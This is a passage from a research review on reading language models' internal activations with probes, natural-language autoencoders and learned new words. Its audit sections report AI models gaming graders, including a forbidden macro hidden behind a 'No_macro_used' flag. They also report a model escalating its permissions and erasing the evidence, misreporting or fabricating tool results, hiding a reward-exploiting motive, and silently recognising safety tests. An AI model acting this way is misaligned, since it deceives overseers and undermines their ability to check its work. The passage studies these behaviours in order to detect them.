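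Probes can miss triggers as well. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model that switches from English to French after a particular nine-token Latin phrase. Probes trained to identify languages classified the triggered activations as English through the middle and later layers. These activations carried the signal that made the model switch, but in directions that ordinary French text doesn't use, so a probe for French couldn't detect it. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a later study of the same family of models, reports that single SAE directions often detected such triggers almost perfectly. But the directions that detected a trigger best were not necessarily the ones that caused the switch.

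### Four explanations for a gap

When an instrument detects something that a description leaves out, there are at least four possible reasons, and each suggests a different remedy.

| Explanation | What should help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The question or prompt was poor | Better instructions, more examples, or a list of possible answers | Classifying requests in words |
| Training taught the model or the verbalizer to stay silent | Undoing that training, or using a different verbalizer | The oracle that couldn't name "leaf" |
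| The information is in a form the verbalizer can't read | Another layer, a conversion of the vector, or a task that makes the model represent it differently | The width of a line |
| No word exists | A new word, or a description built from examples | None of the experiments above |

The same gap can have more than one cause. The Taboo models had learned not to say their secret words, but an oracle trained on the original Qwen could still name them. An oracle trained on a model with the same secret had the added obstacle of starting from a model that had also learned not to say the word.

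It would be hard to show that no word exists by ruling out every other explanation, because someone could always try another prompt or verbalizer. More direct evidence would be a distinction that affects the model's behaviour and that people can learn to recognize from examples but have no word for.

### Probes start from human labels

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so someone has to choose the property beforehand. Pierucci and colleagues point out that such methods are especially good at finding the overlap between a model's concepts and human ones. Choo and colleagues chose the three questions, Bersia and Gaintseva chose the five secret words, and the backdoor studies began with triggers the researchers already knew. These experiments therefore mostly measure unspoken content.

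A probe's labels don't have to be words. English speakers could sort paint samples into two piles, one for the blues that Russians call *goluboy* and one for the darker blues, without knowing either Russian word. Researchers could then use the piles as labels to train a probe on a model's activations for descriptions of those colours. If the probe worked, they could check whether other people could sort new samples using a verbalizer's description. The same test could work for an unnamed concept if people could learn to sort examples of it.

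A method that relies on sorted examples wouldn't work for an untranslatable concept if nobody could sort the examples consistently. Researchers would then need to start with a distinction the model already makes, such as an SAE direction, and test whether changing it has a consistent effect on the model's behaviour. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that the J-space could be used to study how much of a model's internal organization has direct access to words. But low overlap with the J-space isn't enough to identify an untranslatable concept, because a direction that tracks something easy to describe, such as page numbers, could also have little overlap.

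## What verbalizers found in audits of released and deliberately altered models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers had planted the content or already knew the right answer. Auditors usually don't know the answer in advance. They notice odd behavior in a new model, or worry about behavior that nobody has noticed, and have to find the cause. Anthropic used a verbalizer for this before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It described the results in the model's system card, a report that AI companies publish with a new model. Anthropic called the tool an activation oracle there, but the tool wrote free-form descriptions instead of answering questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later presented the main cases as work with NLAs.

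### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish or Arabic to messages written entirely in English. Opus replied in Russian to the late-night message about drinking vodka, and still did so when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian several words before "vodka", at "next", where an SAE direction associated with Russia and Moscow also became active.

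The researchers then searched for language names in the descriptions from five conversations, each with a reply in a different language. The language Opus eventually used appeared long before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer wasn't just prone to mentioning foreign languages.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected the training data because the mentions came early and were persistent. Suppose someone translates a Russian user's message into English for training but forgets to translate the reply. A model trained on such pairs learns that some English messages call for a Russian answer, and detecting slight traces of translation helps it predict which ones. The researchers later found training data of this kind. This is the most convincing result from the audits, because the descriptions led to training data that people could check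 without the verbalizer.

It's less clear what Opus had represented. One description wrongly said the text opened in Russian. Another suggested the text was in broken English, probably translated from Russian. Opus may have represented the user as Russian, the message as a translation, or only that its reply should be in Russian. The faulty data could explain any of these.

### A misreported tool result

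Automated testing showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported the output of its tools. In one case, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

NLA descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before using the tool and then returned to that answer. They mentioned deception only at the misreported number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that Opus registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

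They checked the first part with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE direction contributes to an output. A direction for numbers ending in 91 was active while Opus was still processing the question, and one for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result. Both contributed to the final answer, but the first contributed more.

The graph is good evidence for the earlier calculation. The conclusion that Opus hadn't planned to deceive is weaker, because it relies partly on what the descriptions left out, and verbalizers leave out a lot. The descriptions that did mention deception weren't entirely right. One in the system card described Opus as trying to give "a subtly wrong answer", but 491 was the correct answer, and the false part was the claim that the tool had returned it.

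Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use this case as an example of a workflow in which an NLA suggests a hypothesis and a slower method tests it. In the system card, Anthropic gives the steps in a different order. SAE directions related to bugs and deception raised the suspicion, the attribution graph suggested a more innocent explanation, and the verbalizer's output then supported the idea that Opus recognized that its report was false. The results were consistent across methods, but the case doesn't show that an NLA alone would have led anyone to the explanation.

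Another finding in the system card may reflect the verbalizer's own knowledge rather than that of the model it describes. A well-known experiment from December 2024 gave Claude fictional instructions to play down animal welfare for the sake of a company called Jones Foods. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes mentioned these instructions when a prompt merely had the same format. The final version did so much less often, but the verbalizer's descriptions still mentioned Jones Foods and December 2024, even for a harmless reply. Anthropic concludes that Opus still associated the prompt with the experiment. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of an early Opus 4.6, so it could have supplied the company's name itself, as with "Texas" in the Dallas example.

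### Reasoning about a grader

During training, a program or another model often grades a model's work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, has a section on unspoken awareness of such graders. In one case, the instructions for a coding task forbade macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. Mythos Preview used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of the script. The NLA descriptions described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, but the model's output didn't mention any such trick.

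Bazzani and Mossing summarize a second case, in which an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection and parts of the code as designed to look innocent.

Anyone who read the code in these two cases would probably suspect the same thing, so a verbalizer that recovered only the code from the activations could have reached the same conclusion. To rule this out, researchers could give Mythos Preview the same false label in two contexts, one where it knows the label is false and one where it doesn't, and compare the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' follow-up experiment on rewards, the odd-number test, used Opus 4.6, so it doesn't verify the descriptions of Mythos Preview.

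According to Bazzani and Mossing, using NLAs also revealed apparent reasoning about a grader during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, in cases where neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5 reports that such reasoning is still significant and not always written out.

### Measuring unspoken awareness of a test

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and never wrote that the situation looked like a test, but an NLA description of its activations included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

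To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls. They generated a description for each token and had a second language model judge whether the description showed awareness of a test. For example, a description of a "GPQA-style question" counted because GPQA is a benchmark, but one of an Indian chemistry exam didn't. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them. The researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions showed it.

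By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus never mentioned a test. The blackmail test was the only one where it did so in more than 5% of transcripts. The table combines the results for real coding sessions with other figures from Anthropic's summary.

| Transcripts | Share with NLA-measured awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
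| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal use of Claude Code, a coding tool | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

Both of the flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations.

These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one description out of 50 is enough. If each description has an independent chance $p$ of mentioning a test by mistake, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake is

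$$1 - (1 - p)^{50}$$

An error rate of only 0.1% would flag about 5% of transcripts, and a rate of 0.5% would flag about 22%. The claude.ai result shows that the verbalizer doesn't mention tests at that rate for text in general, but it may mention them more often for text that resembles an exam.

The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it gave a lower rate than counting the transcripts in which Opus openly mentioned a test. This was partly because 50 tokens cover little of a response several thousand tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the open statements didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being evaluated.

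There is separate evidence that Opus 4.6 recognizes tests without mentioning them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* recounts that the UK AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. The question may have led Opus 4.6 to consider the possibility for the first time, which is one reason Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer to read activations from the original response.

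### Belief or benchmark formatting

Because nobody can directly observe whether Opus believes it is in a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three comparisons in which the strength of that belief should differ. The first was between evaluations and real use, as in the table.

For the second, they recorded activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested, subtracted the activations on a matched prompt, and steered Opus with the difference. On all six evaluations they tried, NLA-measured awareness rose when they added this vector and fell when they subtracted it.

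For the third, they had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. One chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Šekrst and Geld object that the results would look the same if Opus represented only that a prompt was artificial or formatted like a benchmark. Benchmarks have more of these features than real conversations, and rewriting a prompt removes some of them. The vector in the steering experiment came from a statement about testing, not from benchmark formatting, so the experiment seems to avoid this problem. But adding the vector puts the idea of testing into the activations, just as Lindsey put in "bread", which would explain why the descriptions then mention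 testing. Subtracting it may make the verbalizer less likely to mention tests, whether or not Opus had represented one.

Steering also changed Opus's behavior. When Anthropic suppressed a direction that contrasts a simulated test conversation with an ordinary one, Opus mentioned tests less often and behaved worse, mostly by cooperating with misuse and harmful instructions. Three other directions for related ideas had much smaller effects. The direction therefore seems to affect how Opus behaves, but Anthropic notes that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how Opus recognizes misuse.

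A better check would keep the format fixed and change only what the model believes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a suitable model, a version of Qwen that Donnelly and colleagues trained to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognized a test, and not to discuss the test in its reasoning. It wrote the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. With a system prompt stating that this was not an evaluation, it wrote the symbol on 0.1% of the same questions. A verbalizer should mention tests much less often with that system prompt if it reads the model's belief, but about as often if it reads the format.

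Donnelly and colleagues tested probes, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles on this model, but not NLAs. They tried to predict the symbol from activations just before the model began to reason. Across four sets of prompts, the best version of each method had a median AUC of 0.66 for probes, 0.72 for the Jacobian lens and 0.63 for activation oracles, where 0.5 is chance. The model may sometimes have recognized a test only while reasoning, so these earlier activations may not have contained all the information needed to predict the symbol.

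### A model trained to hide its motive

Deliberately altered models allow a cleaner test because researchers know what the auditor should find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study listing 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

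The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the altered model and, depending on the experiment, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To succeed, the auditor had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented reward-model biases, not just that it put chocolate in every recipe.

Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found NLA descriptions that connected this to known reward-model biases.

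The researchers trained the NLA on generic text that didn't include the invented documents. But its verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about the Oxford study, and some descriptions named it. The verbalizer could have detected only a strange recipe in the activations and supplied the explanation from what it had already learned. That possibility weakens the evidence that the model was representing the motive while it wrote the recipe, though it hardly matters to an auditor, since the knowledge came from the altered model either way.

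Success also depended on the layer. The successful NLA used activations from just before the middle of the network. Explanations from others, trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who followed the usual practice for choosing a layer would have missed the motive.

The results depended on which training data auditors could search. When they could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, they often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and an NLA didn't help. When they could search all the training data, they mostly looked in the later stages and did worse, but an NLA improved their chances. The NLA didn't help them find many more of the individual behaviors in either case.

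The SAE didn't reliably help in any version of the test. It had directions for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's training on generic text, where that idea is rare. In earlier work, auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the altered model's own data.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) also reports success with more specific training data. The researchers gave Mistral and Qwen models hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert, Lunaria Mousse. They trained SAEs on transcripts in which the models pursued these objectives, after removing what a set of reference models could account for. A direction for the planted objective ranked first in all six paired runs. But the ranking compared those transcripts with ordinary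 ones, so the researchers already knew which prompts brought out the behavior.

### Audit tasks with known answers

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing published a set of smaller audit tasks for NLAs, using Qwen3-8B as the target. Three concern facts about a writer that Qwen represents better than it can report: a blogger's age group, the period a book was written in, and the native language of someone writing in English. The researchers asked Qwen about each fact in 32 ways. For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the text.

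This is good evidence that the NLA recovered unspoken content, but it isn't evidence of privileged access, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

In another task, a judge had to work out from an NLA description whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When it chose the marked wrong option, the researchers removed the mark to see whether the answer changed. In a third type of task, a tool that Qwen needed was broken, and Qwen made up a result without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records". About 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts were wrongly flagged as signs of fabrication.

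All the scores Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the book-period score declined, as described earlier, and the hint and blogger-age scores stopped improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about hints or age. Recovery of secret words and injected concepts kept rising for most of the training, so the verbalizer may need longer to learn to name them.

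The best point to stop training therefore depends on what the auditor is looking for, which they may not know yet.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

Companies often release several models fine-tuned from the same original. An auditor can have a verbalizer describe the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, as Karvonen and colleagues did with an activation oracle. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried this with released NLAs and Taboo models made from four open models. They recovered the secret word for most of the models, using ordinary prompts unrelated to the game.

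The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the auditor didn't need to provoke the hidden behavior or even generate a reply. One of the words, "book", also appeared in descriptions of models with other secrets, so it was weak evidence of any particular secret. Extra training on activation differences raised the average rate at which Qwen's NLA named unfamiliar secret words from 9.2% to 35.8%. For Gemma-3-12B, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

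The NLAs did worse on behavior that a single word couldn't describe. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used Qwen models fine-tuned on bad advice about finance, medicine or sports, similar to those in the oracle experiment. An AI agent used each method to guess what the fine-tuning was about and received a grade from 1 to 5.

| What the agent used | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens, which combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering | 3.55 |
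| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| Conversations with the two models only | 1.80 |

The NLA descriptions usually opened with the genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned financial advice only in passing. The agent treated the recurring genre labels as the main finding and rarely included the bad behavior in its guess. Looking for recurring themes is the usual precaution against confabulated details, but it was the wrong approach here.

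An NLA can also stop working when the model it reads has been fine-tuned extensively. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was unusable on a coding version of that model trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens.

Computation is another limit, because an NLA can write hundreds of tokens about a single activation. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues generated about 4.7 million descriptions to learn which tokens auditors should examine. On three of their four datasets, describing only the 5% of tokens ranked highest by their place in the conversation preserved 95.8% of the success rate from describing every token. Success meant finding at least one description about the threat the researchers had specified in advance.

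### Why an audit would probably miss an unnamed concept

These audits found only things the models had left unsaid that people could easily put into words: a Russian-speaking user, an earlier calculation, a grader, a test or a secret word. Exploiting reward models is a more obscure idea, but the researchers who altered the model had already described it in their invented study.

The language-switching case comes closest to an unnamed concept. Opus may have learned to separate English messages that should get a Russian reply from those that shouldn't. Only a data error made this distinction useful, so nobody had needed a word for it. Once the researchers suspected the error, though, they could explain the distinction in a short phrase.

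The scoring would have missed any description that pointed to a distinction nobody expected. The researchers counted language names, looked for references to tests, and gave the auditor credit only for finding a particular motive.

Auditors also needed a hypothesis they could state in order to check a description. Someone who reads "English prompts paired with Russian replies" knows what to search for in the training data. The steering vector for testing came from a written statement about testing, and the attribution graph was useful because people could recognize "ends in 91". An auditor who read an unfamiliar phrase wouldn't know which data to search or which part of a prompt to change, and would probably dismiss the phrase as a confabulation.

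Training against confabulation could make such phrases rarer. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage in which a language model judge rewarded accurate claims about the text and penalized false ones. Claims about the model's inner state received no reward because the judge couldn't check them. A verbalizer with limited space would therefore get more reward by using it for facts about the text. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

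Auditors could still investigate a phrase they didn't understand. In the language-switching case, the researchers noticed that "Russian" kept appearing before anything in the message seemed to justify it. If an unfamiliar phrase kept appearing in the same way, auditors could compare the model's behavior on the passages that produced it with its behavior on similar passages that didn't. A consistent difference would give them something to study before anyone knew what the phrase meant.

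## Experiments that give a model's concept a new word

An auditor who keeps finding the same unfamiliar phrase in a verbalizer's output could treat it as a name and try to learn what it refers to. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that researchers should create such names, or neologisms, on purpose, because people made their existing words for human concepts, which match a model's concepts poorly.

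### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim start from the premise that people and models divide up the world differently. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity roughly tracked whether a sentence was positive or negative, and people called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues expect the unit to track something that differs from sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. The familiar label makes those differences easy to overlook. They would call the concept "sentiment-M", with M for machine, as a reminder that its meaning is still partly unknown.

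A useful word also has to be neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, and "thing" applies to so much that it conveys almost nothing. A full printout of a model's activations is like the word for the chairs, while a test that records only the model's answers is more like "thing". Words are also easier to combine than descriptions, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

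One objection is that existing words are enough, because a long description can express any concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that such a description may always be possible, but reply that it would be too cumbersome to use. This makes their claim weaker than their title suggests, because on their view a new word might only abbreviate something people could already say at length.

They also reject the idea that the gap will close as models improve, because a model that surpasses people at a task may do so by using concepts that people lack. Their example is a move that surprised expert players when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016.

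They concede that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. Chess players understand "fork" and "pin" because they have played and discussed many games with forks and pins. If a researcher found an unfamiliar direction in Llama's activations and called it "glorp", colleagues could talk about glorp without knowing what it was. Similarly, an English speaker who hears the word *goluboy* doesn't know what it means until they see the paint samples. A new word for a model's concept therefore has to be taught to both the model and people. Most of the experiments have dealt with teaching the model.

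### Teaching one word to a frozen model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught new words to Gemma-3-4B, a small chat model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added one token to its vocabulary and froze all the existing weights, so training could change only the new token's embedding. To teach a word for brief answers, they took 700 ordinary questions and added "Give me a ~short answer." Gemma receives only the embedding, so it can't infer the word's meaning from the letters in "~short".

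Each question came with a chosen response, which a stronger model had written under an instruction to be concise, and a rejected response typical of Gemma's default behavior. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, let $\Delta(y)$ be the change in its log probability since training began:

$$\Delta(y) = \log p_e(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_e$ is the probability with the current embedding $e$, and $p_0$ is the probability before training. The researchers look for the embedding that minimizes the average of

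$$\mathcal{L}(e) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_c)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term falls as the chosen response gains on the rejected one. But it would also fall if both became less likely and the rejected one dropped further, so the second term rewards making the chosen response more likely than it was. Before training, each term is about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2, and training raises the chosen response's log probability by 10 and lowers the rejected one's by 10. The terms then fall to about 0.02 and 0.13.

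After training, the researchers ask Gemma what the word means and call its answer a self-verbalization. This method resembles SelfIE, except that the vector comes from training rather than from the model's processing of a text. Gemma's definition is evidence of how it interprets that vector, not of what it was representing earlier.

The seven concepts in the main experiment, like Lindsey's "bread", came from people. They included short answers, flattery, refusals and wrong answers. The researchers produced the training responses with instructions such as "Be as concise as possible."

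### Words for something closer to a model's own concept

Two experiments trained new words on a model's judgments. In one, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had an earlier Gemma model answer each question several times and score its own answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response, so the new word, "good-M", should stand for whatever Gemma considers good.

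Gemma gave its own answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when prompted for an "extremely good-M" response and 3.2 when prompted for an "extremely not good-M" one. It responded to one request of the second kind, for a tiramisu recipe, by refusing to provide unsafe recipes. Refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. The researchers could therefore learn something about Gemma's standards from its use of the word, but they can state in plain English that it gives refusals low scores. The experiment would better show any difference between good-M and "good" if it included the same measurements for "good".

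In the other, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on responses to which Gemini, a stronger model, assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can state that rule, but they have no everyday word for what such responses have in common. With the new word in the prompt, 67% of new responses met the criterion, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead, so the model had learned a pattern that nobody had described to it. The researchers report how well the word controlled the responses but not how the model defined it, which would have been more interesting here.

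### Replacing the word with its definition

A model's definition of a new word could be a confabulation. To check, Hewitt and colleagues use what they call plug-in evaluation. They remove the new word from the prompt, put the model's definition in its place, and measure whether the behavior stays the same. If Gemma says that "~short" means "precise", they ask for "a precise answer" and count the words. The score is the share of the gap closed between Gemma's default behavior and the training responses:

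$$\text{score} = \frac{x - x_{\text{default}}}{x_{\text{training}} - x_{\text{default}}}$$

Gemma's default answers averaged 787 words, and the training responses averaged 90. Asking for a precise answer reduced Gemma's average to 451 words, 48% of the way to the training average.

The researchers tested two kinds of definition, a single-word synonym and a paragraph of instructions. To get the paragraph, they asked Gemma twelve open questions, such as what "~short" responses are like, and had Gemini condense Gemma's answers.

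| Concept | New word | Paragraph definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The paragraph definitions did almost as well as the new words. But Gemini wrote them after reading Gemma's answers to the questions, which often displayed the behavior as well as describing it. When explaining the word for frequent use of "like", Gemma wrote sentences such as "Okay, so, like, I'm trying to help you understand me". Gemini's paragraph then recommended "like" as a filler word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini inferred this from Gemma's use of "like" rather than from a description of the habit. Anyone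 who read those answers could have done the same, so the paragraph scores are weak evidence that Gemma has information about the word that an observer lacks.

Gemma's synonyms don't have this problem, because Gemini had no part in writing them, but they did much worse. Several seem to reflect the word from which training started. For four of the concepts, the researchers started the new embedding as a copy of the embedding of "single". Gemma's synonyms for the "like" word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", none of which made it use "like" much more. For the wrong-answer word, they were "small", "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro". Training had changed what the embedding made Gemma do, but Gemma apparently still used the old meaning when naming synonyms.

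A high score also doesn't guarantee an accurate definition. The chosen responses for the wrong-answer word were supposed to contain factual errors. The paragraph definition contained instructions for Gemma to answer with a random word or string of characters, misspell things, and avoid complete sentences. It scored 127% because the judge rated the resulting answers as more wrong than the training responses. The definition produced a high score without describing what the researchers had taught, much as an NLA description can identify an activation through false claims.

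The questions may have contributed to the error, because each one included the request "Give me a ~wrong answer". A model that followed this request could have defined the word incorrectly on purpose.

### The word "lack"

In an early experiment with the new word for one-sentence answers, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Its output described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list began with "no", "lack" and "absence". Hewitt recalls in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that the group first thought "lack" was a failure because they had hoped for something like "concise".

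Hewitt and colleagues tested the word "lack" by ending prompts with "Give me a lack answer". This cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about 65% of the gap to the training responses. Gemma's tiramisu recipe ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words machine-only synonyms, meaning words that seem unrelated to people but have much the same effect on a model.

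"Lack" could be evidence of a concept that people don't have, in which brevity and absence are the same idea. According to Hewitt, "lack" reproduced the new word's terse tone better than an explicit request for a single sentence did. The researchers' label may therefore have left out part of what the embedding encoded.

But people already have words for that part, such as "terse". The connection between absence and brevity isn't especially foreign either, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that it meant an answer with most things missing. Gemini responded in the same way, so the association probably comes from English usage or from something in the training of both models, which are from the same company, rather than from a private concept of Gemma's.

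Some of the effect may also have nothing to do with the meaning of "lack", because adding almost any short demand may make answers somewhat shorter. Asking for an "accurate" answer cut Gemma's average from 787 words to 597, and even asking for a "detailed" one cut it slightly, from 778 to 733. Added demands can't be the whole explanation, because asking for "a record answer" left the number of sentences unchanged. Researchers could run the same test with a few hundred random nouns to find out how unusual "lack" is.

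Other examples are easier to explain. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer closed 25% of the gap for flattery, but "unrivaled" is a compliment. "Tiny" closed 24% of the gap for wrong answers, perhaps because a tiny answer leaves out so much. Both look like odd associations with familiar ideas. A better candidate for an unfamiliar concept would be a group of apparently unrelated words that all changed a model's behavior in the same way, if no ordinary description had that effect.

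### Using a word without being able to define it

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on Mistral 7B. Their word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and their word for child-friendly answers, "~kidmode", closed 69.2%. They started both embeddings from that of "general". Most of the synonyms Mistral gave made sense, such as "brief" and "succinct" for the first word and "childlike" and "simple" for the second.

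When Park and colleagues asked Mistral what "~kidmode" answers were, however, it occasionally made up words, including "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It explained "Poornessily" as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim hoped that models would coin words for their own concepts, but this concept was an ordinary one that the researchers had supplied, and Mistral's explanation described it well in plain English. Park and colleagues suspect that Mistral produced the made-up words in place of "~kidmode" because it had never seen that token in a response.

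In these experiments, the new word appeared only in requests, so the model learned to follow it as an instruction. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, wanted words that also named behaviors. They trained a word on pairs of reckless and safe answers about extreme sports, and included questions such as whether an answer contained the named behavior and which of two answers contained more of it. They also let the models write the word. In a preliminary test on two small Qwen models, training only on requests of the form "Give me a ~word answer" failed in 11 of 12 runs to teach the model to reliably recognize the named behavior in new examples.

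With the broader training, three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters recognized and compared examples of reckless sports advice with at least 93% accuracy. Africa and Holmes then asked each model 90 times for a one-word meaning or synonym.

| Model | Most frequent answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | imbalance (24), slight (6), risky (4), wrong (4), careless (3), negligence (3) |
| Gemma-4-31B | understand (30), lied (19), succeed (14) |
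| OLMo-3.1-32B | entity (20), object (16), thing (8) |

Only Qwen's definitions had much to do with recklessness, and its most common one was "imbalance". OLMo's definitions reflected the word's starting embedding, which the researchers had copied from "thing". All three models could tell which answers the word applied to, so their bad definitions don't show that they failed to learn it. But recklessness has an ordinary English name, and two of the three models still couldn't produce anything close to it. Defining a concept with no name would presumably be harder.

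Hewitt acknowledges that nobody yet knows when models can describe what they have learned in this way. The early successes involved concepts that show up in almost every sentence of a response, such as brevity or flattery, and these may be the easiest to describe.

### Examples, explanations and combinations

Models can learn a new word from explanations as well as examples. *Concept Tokens* (2026) describes training a new embedding on written definitions of a concept while the rest of the model stays frozen. A word trained this way for hallucination, meaning made-up facts, increased the behavior when the prompt included a request for it and reduced it when the prompt negated the word. The method needs a written definition, so it can't be used to name a concept that nobody understands yet.

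O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) give an engineering example of the point about shared uses in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They wanted a token that would tell a model it was in a special setting where misbehavior was allowed. They observe that a new token starts with no associations, so they trained a model with 120 billion parameters on about 300 million tokens of documents that showed AI systems in this setting and explained their behavior. The model learned to confine some of its bad behavior to the setting, but the results didn't carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model, and an ordinary English instruction worked at least as well overall.

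A model that is already good at learning from its prompt needs far fewer examples to learn a new word. Hewitt and colleagues also tried putting ten examples of a new word in the prompt instead of training. For five of the concepts, this closed an average of 46% of the gap for Gemma-3-4B and 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A new word should also work in combination with other words if it is to take part in language, but the evidence that it does is mixed. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) reports that separately trained tokens for different skills can work together without further training, although training them can be unstable. But when Park and colleagues put both their words in one prompt, the share of the gap that "~kidmode" closed fell from 69.2% to 23.4%.

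### Teaching grandmasters without any words

All these experiments taught words to models. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead tried to teach people a model's concepts without using words. The model, AlphaZero, is a Google DeepMind chess program that learned only by playing against itself and plays better than any person.

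AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and a worse one that it had considered, and recorded its network's activations along both. They then looked for a direction $v$ that was more active along the better continuation at every step $t$:

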